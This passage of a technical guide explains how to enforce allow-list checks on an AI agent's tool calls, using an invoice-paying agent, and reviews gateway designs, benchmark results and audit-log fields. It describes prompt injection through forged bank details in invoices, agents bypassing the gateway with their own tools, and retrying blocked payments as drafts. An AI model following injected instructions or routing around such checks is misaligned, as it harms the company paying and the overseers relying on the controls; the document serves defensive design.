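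Ameur and colleagues built a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and a tool server. Until a changed tool is approved again, the proxy keeps it off the model's list and refuses any call to it.

Hiding some tools also doesn't limit what an agent can do with the ones it still sees, which is why Surapani and colleagues criticise restrictions that only shorten the list of tools.

Hiding a tool also has a drawback. If the agent needs the tool, it may never try to call it, so an invoice, for example, could stay unpaid with no refusal in the records. Keeping the tool visible with a strict allow-list entry makes this mistake easier to notice.

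### aiAuthZ: rules and keys on another host

Software that runs beside the agent may share files and credentials with it, including the rules and the bank key. Kodathala's aiAuthZ therefore puts the policy, the users' signing keys and the passwords for outside services on a separate host. The agent has no credentials to read or change the policy.

The check starts when software on the user's side signs each message with a secret key that the gateway also holds. The signature covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a random number that works only once. The gateway accepts a message for 300 seconds by default, and the single-use number stops anyone from resending a captured message. Every tool call must then carry the identifier of the latest verified message in its session, so the gateway can apply the sender's permissions even if the text the model has read names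 someone else.

The gateway next checks whether the user's role may call the tool, then whether the arguments fall within the limits, and then whether the call exceeds a rate limit. By default, it returns only a verdict, and the software that runs the agent has to act on it. In an optional mode, the gateway adds the password only after it has allowed the call, and then forwards the call itself. This mode suits the invoice agent better because the bank key never has to be on the agent's machine.

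To see what the signatures contribute, Kodathala compared policies on nine cases adapted from a published study of agent failures. The full design blocked all nine. A version that checked arguments but did not verify the user blocked four. In the other five, an attacker posed as the agent's owner and used a tool that the owner was allowed to use, so a rule about the tool alone would either let the attacker through or block the owner. Kodathala wrote both versions, and the weaker one imitates the Open Agent Passport without running its code. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of verifying the user than for how the two products rank.

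Signatures would not stop the forged bank details, because the clerk really did send the morning's instruction and the injected note takes effect under the clerk's own permissions. Kodathala acknowledges that only the limits on arguments and rates restrict such an attack, so the invoice agent still needs the account rule.

In a banking test of such a rule, a gateway with a list of known payees blocked all seven calls that would have helped the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. When nobody was attacking them, the two models completed 80% of ordinary tasks, down from 100% without the gateway. Neither model had let an attack succeed without the gateway, so in this small test the rule reduced useful work without lowering the measured success of attacks. A company may still want the rule, since the next model or attack may give a different result.

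The separate host also has to be the only route to sensitive tools. Kodathala tested two agent programs that still had their own tools for running commands, handling files and reaching the web. The model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. Kodathala offers three remedies: having a program scan the agent's configuration for overlapping tools, blocking every network connection except the one to the gateway, and keeping all the passwords in the gateway. The last is the strongest because a call that avoids the gateway has no password to use.

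### How three products do it

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy puts the check in AWS's gateway, between the agent and its tools. Its rules are written in Cedar, which refuses any request that matches no permission and lets a matching prohibition override every permission, so default deny and the right order of verdicts need no extra code. The rules can't look up a supplier's bank account, so the company could compare account details in a wrapper around send_payment. The gateway also can't control a payment that the agent makes through another connection.

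In April 2026, Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that works with existing agent frameworks (Microsoft, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*, the toolkit's policy engine intercepts each action before it runs and accepts rules written in YAML or the policy languages Cedar and Rego. The engine is stateless, meaning it does not remember earlier calls.

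A newer module, the Agent Control Specification, defines eight points in an agent's work where software can consult a policy, including one just before a tool call. In Microsoft's example, an agent must not email anyone outside the company, and the same policy file works whether the agent's software is written in Python or in JavaScript for Node. The policy's verdict can be to allow, warn, deny or escalate, and the agent's software carries it out. Microsoft plans to make the specification the policy language of the toolkit's next version. The specification's published example still has a beta version number.

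The agent's software must pass the policy a snapshot containing all the information about the session that the policy uses. For send_payment, the snapshot would have to include the number of payments made that day, and the software would also have to supply the supplier's registered account. Even a correct policy can produce the wrong decision if these values are wrong, so whoever builds the agent should take them from the company's systems and ensure that the model can't change them.

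Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a hook called PreToolUse that runs before each tool call. Uchibeke lists it among the places where the Open Agent Passport already works in production. Claude Code waits for the hook's result, so an outside policy can stop a command before it starts. Like any check in the agent's own software, the hook can inspect the proposed command but not the actions of other programs the command may launch, unless those programs make tool calls of their own.

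The hook's configuration needs protection too. Kodathala cites a 2025 vulnerability in a popular coding agent that let a code repository supply malicious settings, which ran when the agent opened it. Files the agent downloads should therefore not be able to replace the settings that control its permissions.

### When the checker fails

If the policy engine crashes, the supplier register is offline, or the check takes too long, the enforcement point has to either refuse the call (failing closed) or let it pass without a verdict (failing open).

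The Open Agent Passport fails closed by default. An operator can switch it to fail open during development or migration, and the log then records the override. Microsoft's specification also fails closed when the policy, its supporting evidence or the verdict cannot be processed.

A system can fail open even if nobody intended it to. *AEGIS* (2026), which is unrelated to the firewall of the same name, limits the resources that tools can use and stores a description of each tool. If a tool's description is missing, the system treats the call as outside its policy and does not apply the limits. This may be acceptable for controlling resource use, but in an allow list it would reverse default deny, because a tool that nobody had reviewed would face fewer restrictions than a reviewed one.

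Refusing is clearly better for send_payment, because the company can usually pay an invoice an hour later but may not be able to recover a fraudulent payment. The case for refusing is weaker for search_invoices, which changes nothing. A company that wants searches to continue during an outage should write that exception into the entry rather than leave it to a general error handler.

Because the checker fails closed, an outage stops all the agent's work. A company with one gateway should expect some mornings when the agent can't make payments, so the clerk needs another way to pay urgent invoices, and that route should have its own approval. Failing closed will not protect much if staff get used to turning off the check whenever it is slow.

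The refusal should also show whether the call broke a rule or the check could not be completed. In Uchibeke's contest, 173 of 2,419 denials occurred because the call had missing or badly formed information. The agent may be able to correct and resend such a call, but a payment to the wrong account should go to a person. If there is an outage, the agent should wait before retrying.

### Cached lists and late revocation

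An enforcement point may keep a copy of the allow list to save time. If it refreshes the copy every ten minutes and the owner withdraws send_payment just after a refresh, the agent can keep sending payments for almost ten minutes. It could send up to 10,000 euros in that time under the entry's limits.

Refreshing copies of the allow list more often reduces the delay before a change takes effect, but adds requests to the central list. The owner's system can also notify every enforcement point when an entry changes, though a notice may not arrive. Reading the current entry on every call is safer for tools with irreversible effects, while a slightly old copy is often good enough for search_invoices.

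Storing verdicts is riskier than storing the list. *ElephantBroker* (2026), a system that manages an agent's memory and tool use, stores verdicts for combinations of tool and arguments it has already evaluated, and can return one in under 5 milliseconds. This would be a mistake for send_payment, because a second payment with the same supplier, invoice, account and amount is probably a duplicate. The first payment should have closed the invoice, but a stored "allow" would skip the test that catches the duplicate.

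A call that waits for approval has the same problem, because the owner may withdraw the entry or the supplier's account may change while a clerk looks at the payment. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) describes an approval process that checks the agent's current permissions again after the person approves the call. If someone has revoked them, the call does not run. Each approval also contains a single-use code, which the software uses up before contacting the outside service, so one approval cannot release two payments.

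A short gap will remain between the last test and the moment the bank acts. A revocation that arrives in that gap is too late, unless the payment service offers a way to cancel the payment.

### How much time the check adds

Published figures for the delay range from well under a millisecond to more than 50 milliseconds.

| System | Reported delay | What the figure covers | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
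| Open Agent Passport | 53 ms median | Processing on the server, without the client's network trip or the audit write | 1,000 requests to a cloud service |
| Aegis | 8.3 ms median | Interception, an HTTP round trip, content scanning and policy tests | 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation |
| SchemaCaps proxy | 0.47 ms per call | Argument validation and a policy test in a local proxy | Five runs of 500 iterations on a two-core machine |
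| Microsoft's toolkit | Under 1 ms | Policy enforcement, by Microsoft's own account | Not given with the claim |

These figures measure different work, so they do not show that one design is a hundred times faster than another. Evaluating the policy takes about 15 of the Open Agent Passport's 53 milliseconds. The rest goes to looking up the agent's permissions, signing the decision and handling the connection. The Aegis figure includes the round trip that the Passport figure leaves out, but only within a local installation. Ameur and colleagues measured ordinary calls to tools whose definitions had not changed. When a definition changes, their proxy checks once whether the old approval still holds, which takes a median of 22 milliseconds and took 10.5 seconds in the worst case.

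Help Net Security reports that Microsoft's engine makes 99% of decisions in less than 0.1 milliseconds. That leaves little time for a trip to another machine, so the figure probably covers only evaluating rules within the same program. Kodathala's figure for aiAuthZ, at most 0.03 milliseconds, has the same limitation. Its design puts the gateway on a separate host, so the network trip would add to the delay.

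Running the check locally can be slower than running it in the cloud. The Open Agent Passport took a median of 174 milliseconds in local mode, more than three times as long as in the cloud version, because local mode started a new Python process for each check.

The time a check takes can depend far more on what it does than on where it runs. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts the check in the core of the operating system, reports 11.3 microseconds for all the steps that do not use a language model. Adding one step in which a model judges the call brings the total to about 358 milliseconds, about 30,000 times as long. The account rule for send_payment needs only a lookup in the supplier register, not a model, but these measurements do not include that lookup.

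Even the slower figures hardly matter for the invoice agent. If it handles 300 invoices a month with five calls each, a delay of 53 milliseconds per call adds about 80 seconds a month. By comparison, a single call to a language model took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds in Kodathala's tests. An agent that makes thousands of calls a minute would need a test on its own hardware, with its own rules, that measures the slowest calls as well as the median delay.

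## Testing what the check stops and what it lets through

Besides the delay, a company needs to know how often the check is wrong. To find out, it has to count both the harmful calls that get through and the legitimate tasks that agents can no longer complete.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test runs the same agent on the same tasks, with the same attacks, once with the check and once without it. *ActGov* (2026), which presents a system for validating agents' actions, uses three measures. Clean utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Attacked utility is the share of attacked runs in which it still completes the user's task. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. A check that blocked everything would stop almost every attack, but it would also prevent the agent from completing any tasks.

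*CT0* (2026) shows why the number of successful attacks is misleading by itself. One guard reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but completed tasks fell from 23 to 13 out of 32. With another guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. The two guards might seem about equally good from the attack figures alone.

The model's caution can also make a check look better than it is. If the model ignores the forged note in an invoice, no harmful call reaches the check, so the run doesn't test the entry for send_payment. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a policy engine that remembers earlier calls, therefore assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. The researchers ask whether the policy allows any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. They check whether it forbids a tool the attack needs, replay a known attack where the benchmark supplies one,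 and have another model search for an attack that the policy allows. This method suits an allow list, which has to work even when the model has been misled.

Applying a policy to recorded calls takes fewer resources than running the agent again, but it can make the policy look more effective than it is. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) uses recorded runs and states that it assumes a blocked agent finds no workaround. The invoice agent might try draft_payment after a refusal, so at least part of the test should use a live agent.

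### The Open Agent Passport contest

Uchibeke tested the Open Agent Passport in a public contest where people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making forbidden transfers. By March 2026, the contest had produced 4,437 authorisation decisions in 1,151 sessions. Uchibeke compares the easiest of the contest's five tiers with the hardest.

| | Permissive policy | Restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|
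| Rules | Any payee, high limits | No capabilities, a limit of $0 |
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Decisions by the policy engine | 586 | 1,911 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

(Seven of the successes came from an early period before the policy engine was fully connected.)

Both tiers used the same model and checking software, so the test compared two policies. No group had the check switched off. The engine denied only five calls under the permissive policy. Under the restrictive policy, it denied every call that reached it, as a policy with no capabilities and a $0 limit should. None of the participants in that tier found a way around the check, but this does not show how well a policy would work if it also had to let real payments through, because the restrictive tier had no legitimate work to complete.

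The participants chose which tiers to attempt, and the hardest one attracted more persistent attackers. That probably makes the zero result more impressive, but Uchibeke acknowledges that the participants leaned towards social engineering and that more capable attackers might do better. The participants also couldn't read the policy. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the product, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

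A companion paper, *APort Vault* (2026), replays the recorded attacks with the authorisation layer removed. This is closer to a fair test because the attacks stay the same, although the attackers cannot adapt their messages to the agent's new replies. The paper's largest categories among the 4,371 attacks were false claims of authority (1,609) and direct requests for a transfer (1,423), while only 144 counted as prompt injection. The invoice agent faces a different mix, since its attackers write invoices and never talk to it directly.

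### Progent: rules tested with and without attacks

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested an allow list much closer to the one for the invoice agent. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as an exact recipient, a maximum number or a text pattern. Prohibitions override permissions, and the default is to refuse, as in the invoice agent's check. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and a suggestion to try other tools or arguments.

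As in ToolFence, a language model writes the first set of rules before the agent reads any outside text. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that can prove whether any values satisfy a set of conditions, then checks whether the new rules would allow a call that the old ones did not. If they would, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically. In the experiments, only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval.

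The researchers tested Progent on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, with attackers' instructions planted in the results of tool calls. ASB covers ten other scenarios. In a revised version of the paper from May 2026, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. For ASB, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) quotes Progent's utility figures for AgentDojo. When nobody attacked the agent, it completed 79.4% of tasks without Progent and 76.3% with it. Under attack, it completed 54.0% without Progent and 61.3% with it. Blocking the attacker's call can therefore help the agent complete the user's task, because the agent gets an error and may return to its work.

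This is better evidence than the contest because the agent, tasks and attacks were the same on both sides. The setting was also unfavourable to Progent, because the researchers automatically approved every proposed expansion of the rules, as a careless user might. When the first set of rules was left unchanged, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. None succeeded when a person reviewed the rules and each expansion, though the researchers assumed the reviewer would never allow payments to an unrestricted list of recipients.

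In a comparison with Progent, a filter that only chose which tools the agent could use let more attacks through and reduced utility more. The filter could only remove a tool completely or leave it available with any arguments. This result is a reason to write argument limits for a tool like send_payment, despite the extra work.

The results are limited because the agent and the rule writer were both GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may fall for fewer of these attacks. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, had an attack success rate of only 6.8% without Progent and 0.5% with it. The researchers also excluded two travel attacks that steered the agent towards one legitimate hotel instead of another, because even a person could not tell that anything was wrong. That exclusion fits Progent's scope, but it means the results don't cover harm done entirely through permitted calls.

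An attacker who knows about the rules may do better than a standard benchmark suggests. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks designed for Progent, including text that asked the model to widen the rules, and found that they raised the attack success rate only marginally. *guardscope* (2026) counts only one published study that has tested a policy-based monitor against adaptive attacks. That study also tested Progent, which withstood the attacks, but it used a single attack template.

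### Aegis: 48 attacks and 500 ordinary calls

In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao report that their firewall blocked all 48 attacks in a test set. They chose the attacks themselves, based on documented techniques and earlier benchmarks. The largest groups were database injection and prompt injection, with eleven each. The others included attempts to run system commands and read sensitive files.

The perfect score is limited evidence for an allow list, because Aegis also scans the text of each call for 22 patterns of suspicious content. These patterns cover much the same categories as the attacks, so the result mainly shows that the patterns work on known techniques. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the firewall may miss new variants. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of all attacks, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%.

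The scan would also do little for the invoice agent, because a payment to the forged account contains four ordinary values.

Yuan and colleagues also ran 500 benign calls, and Aegis wrongly flagged six, or 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries with an "or" condition that resembled one of the attack patterns. The researchers suggest an exception for the affected tool. At the same rate, an agent that makes 1,500 calls a month would trigger about 18 false alarms, although the invoice agent sends no queries of this kind. The test counted single calls, so it doesn't show how many tasks would have failed.

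### What a check on single calls cannot see

An agent can use a permitted tool for the wrong purpose. The invoice agent may write to suppliers about missing information, but it could use the same tool and address to send a false promise of early payment. The allow list can limit the recipient and the length of the message, but it can't ensure that the content is appropriate. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, built a test set in which every violation uses a permitted tool, so a check of tool names alone would miss them all. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an audit of three agent frameworks, none of which checked argument values by default.

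Calls that are each acceptable on their own can also cause harm in sequence. Suppose the agent calls read_invoice and receives supplier S-2071's prices. It then calls send_email to ask another supplier about a missing order number and includes those prices in the message. The agent is allowed to read the invoice, and the recipient is a registered supplier, so both calls match their entries in the allow list. But the company has disclosed S-2071's prices to a competing supplier.

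*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) shows that for some rules, even a complete record of one run cannot reveal a violation. For example, a company might require the agent to pay two suppliers with the same terms equally promptly. One morning's run can look normal, and the difference in payment times appears only when someone compares that run with another. The paper proves that if a monitor reads each run separately and never flags a compliant one, it will detect no violations of this type.

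Some effects bypass the check. Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its tools, but in that mode it does not cover tools built into the agent. An approved tool may have effects that its arguments do not reveal, and its code may change while its definition stays the same. The check also does not cover the agent's final answer, which isn't a tool call. If a forged invoice leads the model to tell the clerk that a supplier has new bank details, the clerk may enter them in the supplier record. Every later payment to the attacker would then pass the account rule.

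### Checks that remember earlier calls

These faults come partly from using a simple allow list, and a better monitor would keep a history. Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that do so. One, SEAgent, looks for forbidden patterns in a graph of an agent's interactions. Others check the order of events or keep a running total. With a history, the company could, for instance, limit the total it pays one supplier in a week.

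But a rule based only on history can block too many emails when it is used to stop the price leak. If reading an invoice such as S-2071's blocked emails to all other suppliers, the agent could hardly email any supplier by mid-morning.

A data-flow check tries to follow the information. Fides, one such system, labels each message, tool argument and tool result by how confidential and trustworthy it is, and compares the labels with the rules before a call runs. For example, the result of read_invoice could carry a label that restricts it to the finance department and S-2071. The check would then block any call that would send it to anyone else.

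Because the model mixes its inputs, it is hard to tell which of the ten invoices it has read influenced a sentence in an email. A cautious system would put all ten labels on the message and block a harmless question about an order number. For the invoice agent, it may be simpler to start a new session for each invoice and let send_email write only to that invoice's supplier. If lookup_supplier and search_invoices were also limited to that supplier, the model would have no other supplier's prices to disclose.

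Both approaches also depend on information someone has to supply. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor for rules that depend on earlier calls, with machine-checked proofs for its core. The application still has to define each tool's effects, classify the sources of data and issue approvals correctly. Even with the proofs, the monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from the policy. A reliable tool can also return text that an attacker wrote, so labelling the tool as trusted does not make its output safe.

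Limits can fail when several agents share a task. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and passes the job to two helpers, each with permission to buy one. Each helper stays within its limit, but together they buy two. Retrying after a timeout can have the same result, because the first purchase may have gone through. A shared counter, like the one for the daily payment limit, therefore has to cover every helper and retry.

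The effect on legitimate work varies. In tests of Sapien's history-based policies, the agent completed about as many of 97 tasks as with no policy or an ordinary allow list. CaMeL separates planning from untrusted data and controls where the data may go. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested it under attack in seven task areas with the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. Only 0.5% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 42% of tasks, compared with 62% without protection. It completed none in shopping, everyday tasks and GitHub, where the agent often has to act on what it finds along the way. These figures need some caution because Ma and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system.

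History and data-flow checks are worth adding where the company can say exactly what must not happen, such as disclosing one supplier's prices to another. They help much less when the agent sends a permitted email for the wrong purpose.

### MetaPermit: letting a model judge the purpose

Ma and colleagues' MetaPermit system uses a language model to judge the purpose of a call, but fixed rules determine the verdict. For each call, the model fills in five attributes.

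- Does the user want an action or just a conversation?
- Is the user's goal clear?
- Does the call risk irreversible harm or the disclosure of private data?
- Does the tool serve the user's goal?
- Does the user's request justify the arguments?

For each of five attributes, the model can choose only from a short list of values. Software then applies an ordered list of rules to the five chosen values, and refuses the call if the model's output is incomplete or no rule matches. Suppose Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500, but her transaction history contains a note with an instruction to send the money to Eve instead. The model should mark the tool as serving Alice's goal but the recipient as not matching her request. The software then refuses the payment under a rule that doesn't have to name Bob or Eve.

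Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 attacks against each of two models. The check cut the attack success rate from 26.5% to zero for Qwen3-235B, and from 2.9% to 0.08% for MiniMax-M2.7, which resisted most attacks without it. In the six attacks that still counted as successes, the attacker's text appeared only in the model's reasoning and no harmful call ran. The effect on useful work depended heavily on the kind of task, as these results for Qwen3-235B under attack show.

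| Task area | Tasks completed without a check | With MetaPermit |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 65% | 77% |
| Travel | 54% | 70% |
| Banking | 71% | 65% |
| Slack | 67% | 50% |
| GitHub | 69% | 19% |
| Everyday tasks | 61% | 15% |
| Shopping | 45% | 9% |

The three areas with the largest losses come from a newer benchmark with open-ended tasks. Ma and colleagues derived the five attributes from the tasks in AgentDojo, which supplies the other four areas, so part of the difference may come from tuning the attributes to AgentDojo. They also report that the Qwen3-235B agent completed the task while the attack failed in 50.1% of runs with MetaPermit and 50.9% without it, so although MetaPermit stopped the attacks, it did not increase this share overall.

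Fixed rules for the verdict seem to help. When the same model received the same information and just answered "allow" or "deny", the agent completed 13% of tasks in a smaller sample, compared with 29% under MetaPermit. Fixed rules also let people see which attribute led to a refusal. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues supplied 95 malicious calls directly, along with text that revealed the rules and told the model which values to choose. The text often changed the model's assessment of risk, but none of the calls passed.

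The main risk is that the model fills in an attribute wrongly, because the rules cannot detect the error. Its answers also vary. Ma and colleagues submitted each of 50 calls 20 times with identical inputs, and only 42% of the calls received the same verdict every time. When the model answered "allow" or "deny" directly, only 32% did. A single successful test is therefore weak evidence about the next run. A clerk would also struggle to understand why the agent could send an email on Monday but not an identical one on Tuesday.

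For send_payment, the account rule is a better choice because the clerk's general request doesn't include a recipient for the model to compare an account with. A model's judgement could be more useful for send_email, after the fixed rules have approved the recipient. The model should only be able to refuse an email or send it to a clerk, so that a wrong answer cannot override the list.

### An acceptance test for the invoice agent

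Before the agent handles real money, the company can run it with a test bank account and a mail server that delivers nothing. The finance department should decide before the test how many legitimate tasks it can accept the check blocking. Someone who did not write the allow list entries should choose at least some of the attacks.

| What to try | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Process 60 past invoices with the check and without it, including rare cases such as a credit note | The number of completed tasks falls by no more than the agreed amount |
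| Process the same invoices again, with forged bank details added to some of them | No payment or draft goes to a forged account, and the agent still handles the other invoices |
| Send calls directly to the gateway for 500.00 euros, 500.01 euros and a 21st payment in one day | The gateway allows the first and holds the other two for a clerk |
| Send calls with another supplier's account, no account, an expired entry and a changed tool definition | The gateway refuses all of them |
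| Read one supplier's invoice, then try to email its prices to another supplier | The software refuses the email, or the owner accepts the gap in writing |
| Try to pay from the agent's machine without using the gateway | The bank rejects the request because it has no key |
| Disconnect the supplier register and try to pay | The gateway refuses the payment and reports that the check failed |

Sending calls directly to the gateway tests whether the rules would still work if the model were misled. Each call needs only one run, as long as no model helps decide whether to allow it. The tests with invoices need several runs because the model may act differently each time. If none of 60 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 5%, so the company should keep the payment limits low at first.

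## Writing the audit record: which fields and why

Suppose the invoice agent passes its acceptance test and starts paying real suppliers. A month later, the head of accounts payable asks why invoice INV-5561 is still unpaid. The agent's session ended long ago, and the clerk remembers only that the morning's run finished, so the answer has to come from the audit record that the gateway wrote when it allowed or refused the call.

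### From questions to fields

Someone investigating a call will want to know which agent made it, for whom, on what task, with which arguments, under which rule and list version, and with what result. Each field in the record should help answer one of these questions, because any other field takes up space and may store personal data for no reason.

| Group | Question | Needed for every call | Worth adding when the risk is higher |
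|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and delegation | Which agent acted, and for whom? | Agent, verified user, enforcement point | Agent release, how the software verified the user, any helper agents in between |
| Task and session | What was the agent working on? | Task and session identifiers | Hash of the user's request, earlier results that the model had read |
| Tool | What exactly did it call? | Server, tool name, version, definition hash | Effect class |
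| Arguments | What did it ask the tool to do? | Arguments as checked | Original text before normalisation |
| Decision | Why did the gateway allow or refuse the call? | Verdict, list version, matched entry, reason code | Result of each test, trusted values used |
| Approval | Who released a held call? | None | Approver, their answer, what they saw on the screen |
| Times | When did it happen? | Arrival of the call, decision | Time of the approval |
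| Outcome | What did the call do? | Status, finishing time | The bank's payment reference, hash of the result |

The third column is enough for search_invoices, but a record for send_payment should have both. Surapani and colleagues mention a similar compromise, keeping a full history of causes for high-risk actions and a summary for the rest, because a complete history takes a lot of resources to store and search.

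The audit record needs separate fields for the agent and the user. If the software writes the clerk's name in a single "actor" field, the log shows her making a payment she never saw. If it writes only the agent's name, nobody knows whom to ask about the payment. Many companies seem to have this problem. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey report, found that 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity. As in the check, the software has to take the user's name from the verified session and never from the model.

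The task identifier links all the calls from one morning's run. Surapani and colleagues note that when several agents share the work, an agent in the middle may discard or shorten what the user approved. Each helper's calls should therefore carry the original task identifier.

The gateway should record the normalised copy of the arguments that it checked, since that is the copy it would have sent. It may have to mask some values first to protect personal data, but it can mask too much. *Audit Every Tool Call Your Agents Make to MCP Servers* (martyn, 2026) describes a commercial gateway from Zuplo that records the caller, the route and the destination server on every entry but never writes customer request bodies to the log. An MCP call carries its arguments in the request body, so a log like this would probably show that the agent tried to use send_payment and failed, but not which account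 it tried to pay.

Fixed reason codes are more useful than free-text explanations, because people can count them and software can act on them. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that derives narrow, short-lived permissions from each user request. One of its codes means that the request was unclear, so the software can ask the user to clarify. Another means that the arguments went beyond what the user asked for, so the software should not send the same call again.

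If an entry requires approval, the record should store the values that actually appeared on the approver's screen, because the approver's name alone is weak evidence. If the screen showed a payment of 900 euros to S-2071 but left out the account number, the clerk's approval is no evidence that the account was right. Surapani and colleagues want the approver to see the operation, its target, the arguments, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced the request and the limits of the agent's authority.

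The outcome field also needs more values than "succeeded" and "failed", because an agent can leave something behind without completing an action. Zhu and Wang count a draft that goes beyond the user's request as an unsafe result, since someone may later release it. In their tests with real models, no unsafe action ran to completion, but the system accepted unsafe drafts in 9% to 27% of the tasks that involved an attack or a mismatch with the request. A log of completed actions alone would have missed those drafts. The researchers wrote the synthetic tasks themselves, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. For the invoice agent, "draft created" and "payment sent" should be different outcomes.

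### Recording refused calls

A log of only the calls that ran would show a company where its money went, but it would leave out the refused call from the morning of the forged invoice. That call is the only sign that someone tried to redirect a payment, and the attacker may try again with another supplier's name.

Logging refusals also makes it easier to understand what the agent did next. If the agent was refused send_payment and then called draft_payment with the same account, a log without the refusal would show only an unexplained draft. Surapani and colleagues add that a system that cannot explain its refusals cannot distinguish correct ones from mistakes. The owner can later use the same records to find outdated entries in the allow list.

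The Zuplo log records a refused call as "denied", along with the caller's identity. A separate field shows whether a failure came from the gateway, the outside server or the client, so an investigator can tell a refusal by the gateway from an error on, for example, a bank's server.

In the outline of the check given earlier, a call with a badly formed argument raises an error before the software writes the decision record. The code that handles the error should therefore write a shorter record with the time, the session, the reason for the error and whatever it could read of the call.

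### One record before the call and one after

Before sending an allowed call, the gateway writes the decision record and waits for the storage system to confirm the write. If the write fails, the gateway refuses the call. When the bank replies, the gateway writes an outcome record with the same call identifier.

The gateway writes one record at the start of each call and another at the end, so if it crashes between the two, the first remains in the log. A single record at the end would be simpler, but if the gateway crashed just after the bank had paid, the company's log would contain no trace of the payment. A single record at the start could not include the result.

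| When the gateway crashes | What the log contains | What happened at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Before it writes the decision record | Nothing | Nothing |
| After the decision record, before it sends the call | "Allow", with no outcome | Nothing |
| After it sends the call, before it writes the outcome record | "Allow", with no outcome | The bank may have paid, refused or never received the call |
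| After it writes the outcome record | Both records | What the outcome record says |

The second and third rows look identical in the log, so a reader can tell from the log which payment is in doubt but not whether the money left. After a restart, the gateway should search the log for allowed calls with no recorded outcome and ask the bank about each one, using the call identifier as a reference if the bank's service accepts one. It can then write the missing outcome record and mark it as recovered, with the time of the enquiry.

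The gateway should not automatically resend the payment, because the bank may already have made it. If the bank offers no way to look up a payment, the outcome stays "unknown" and a clerk checks the account statement. Until the clerk has done so, the payment should still count toward the daily limit of 20. Otherwise, a series of crashes could let the agent exceed the limit.

A refused call needs only a decision record, since the gateway sends nothing to the bank. A held payment that goes through needs at least three records: one for the first decision, with the verdict "ask", one for the second decision, when the gateway checks the call again after the clerk approves it, and one for the outcome.

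### The refused payment in full

Here is the decision record for the payment of 320 euros to the account given in the forged note. The company starts a new session for each invoice, so the list of earlier results is short.

```json
{
  "record_type": "decision",
  "record_id": "rec-88213",
  "call_id": "call-40972",
  "received_at": "2026-10-14T07:12:44.318Z",
  "decided_at": "2026-10-14T07:12:44.327Z",
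  "enforcement_point": "payments-gateway-1",
  "agent": "invoice-agent",
  "agent_release": "4.2.0",
  "user": "clerk-17",
  "user_verified_by": "signed message msg-3306",
  "helper_agents": [],
  "task_id": "daily-invoices-2026-10-14",
  "session_id": "ses-9042",
  "request_hash": "sha256:51ce...",
  "results_read": ["call-40971: read_invoice, INV-5561"],
  "server": "payments.example.internal",
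  "tool": "send_payment",
  "tool_version": "2.3.1",
  "definition_hash": "sha256:9f2c...",
  "effect": "irreversible",
  "arguments": {
    "supplier_id": "S-2071",
    "invoice_id": "INV-5561",
    "account": "77350164",
    "amount": 320.00
  },
  "list_version": 12,
  "entry": "invoice-agent/send_payment",
  "tests": {
    "supplier_id": "pass",
    "invoice_id": "pass",
    "account": "fail",
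    "amount": "pass",
    "calls_today": "pass, 7 of 20"
  },
  "trusted_values": {
    "account": "40112298",
    "source": "supplier register, S-2071, revision 3"
  },
  "verdict": "deny",
  "reason": "account_not_registered",
  "approver": null,
  "shown_to_approver": null,
  "outcome": "not_sent"
}
```

In an allowed call, the last field would be "pending" until the outcome record arrived.

An investigator can reconstruct most of the event from this record. Shortly after 07:00 UTC on 14 October, the agent was working through the day's invoices on an instruction that clerk-17 had signed. In this session it had read INV-5561 but not called lookup_supplier. It then asked to pay 320 euros to account 77350164. The tool's version and definition matched the approved ones, and the supplier, invoice, amount and daily count all passed their checks. The account did not match the one in the supplier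 register, so the gateway refused the call nine milliseconds after it arrived and sent nothing to the bank.

The next step is to open the stored invoice. If 77350164 appears in a note about new bank details, the agent probably got the number from that note, since it had read nothing else from outside. Other records from session ses-9042 show whether the agent then tried draft_payment.

The record can't show whether the note was fraudulent or the supplier really changed banks. To find out, someone has to call the supplier on a number from the company's own files. But the head of accounts payable now knows why the invoice is unpaid and what to ask.

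### What a missing field costs

Without the list version, an investigator has to interpret the record using today's list. This affects even the currency of the 320.00, because only the list entry specifies euros.

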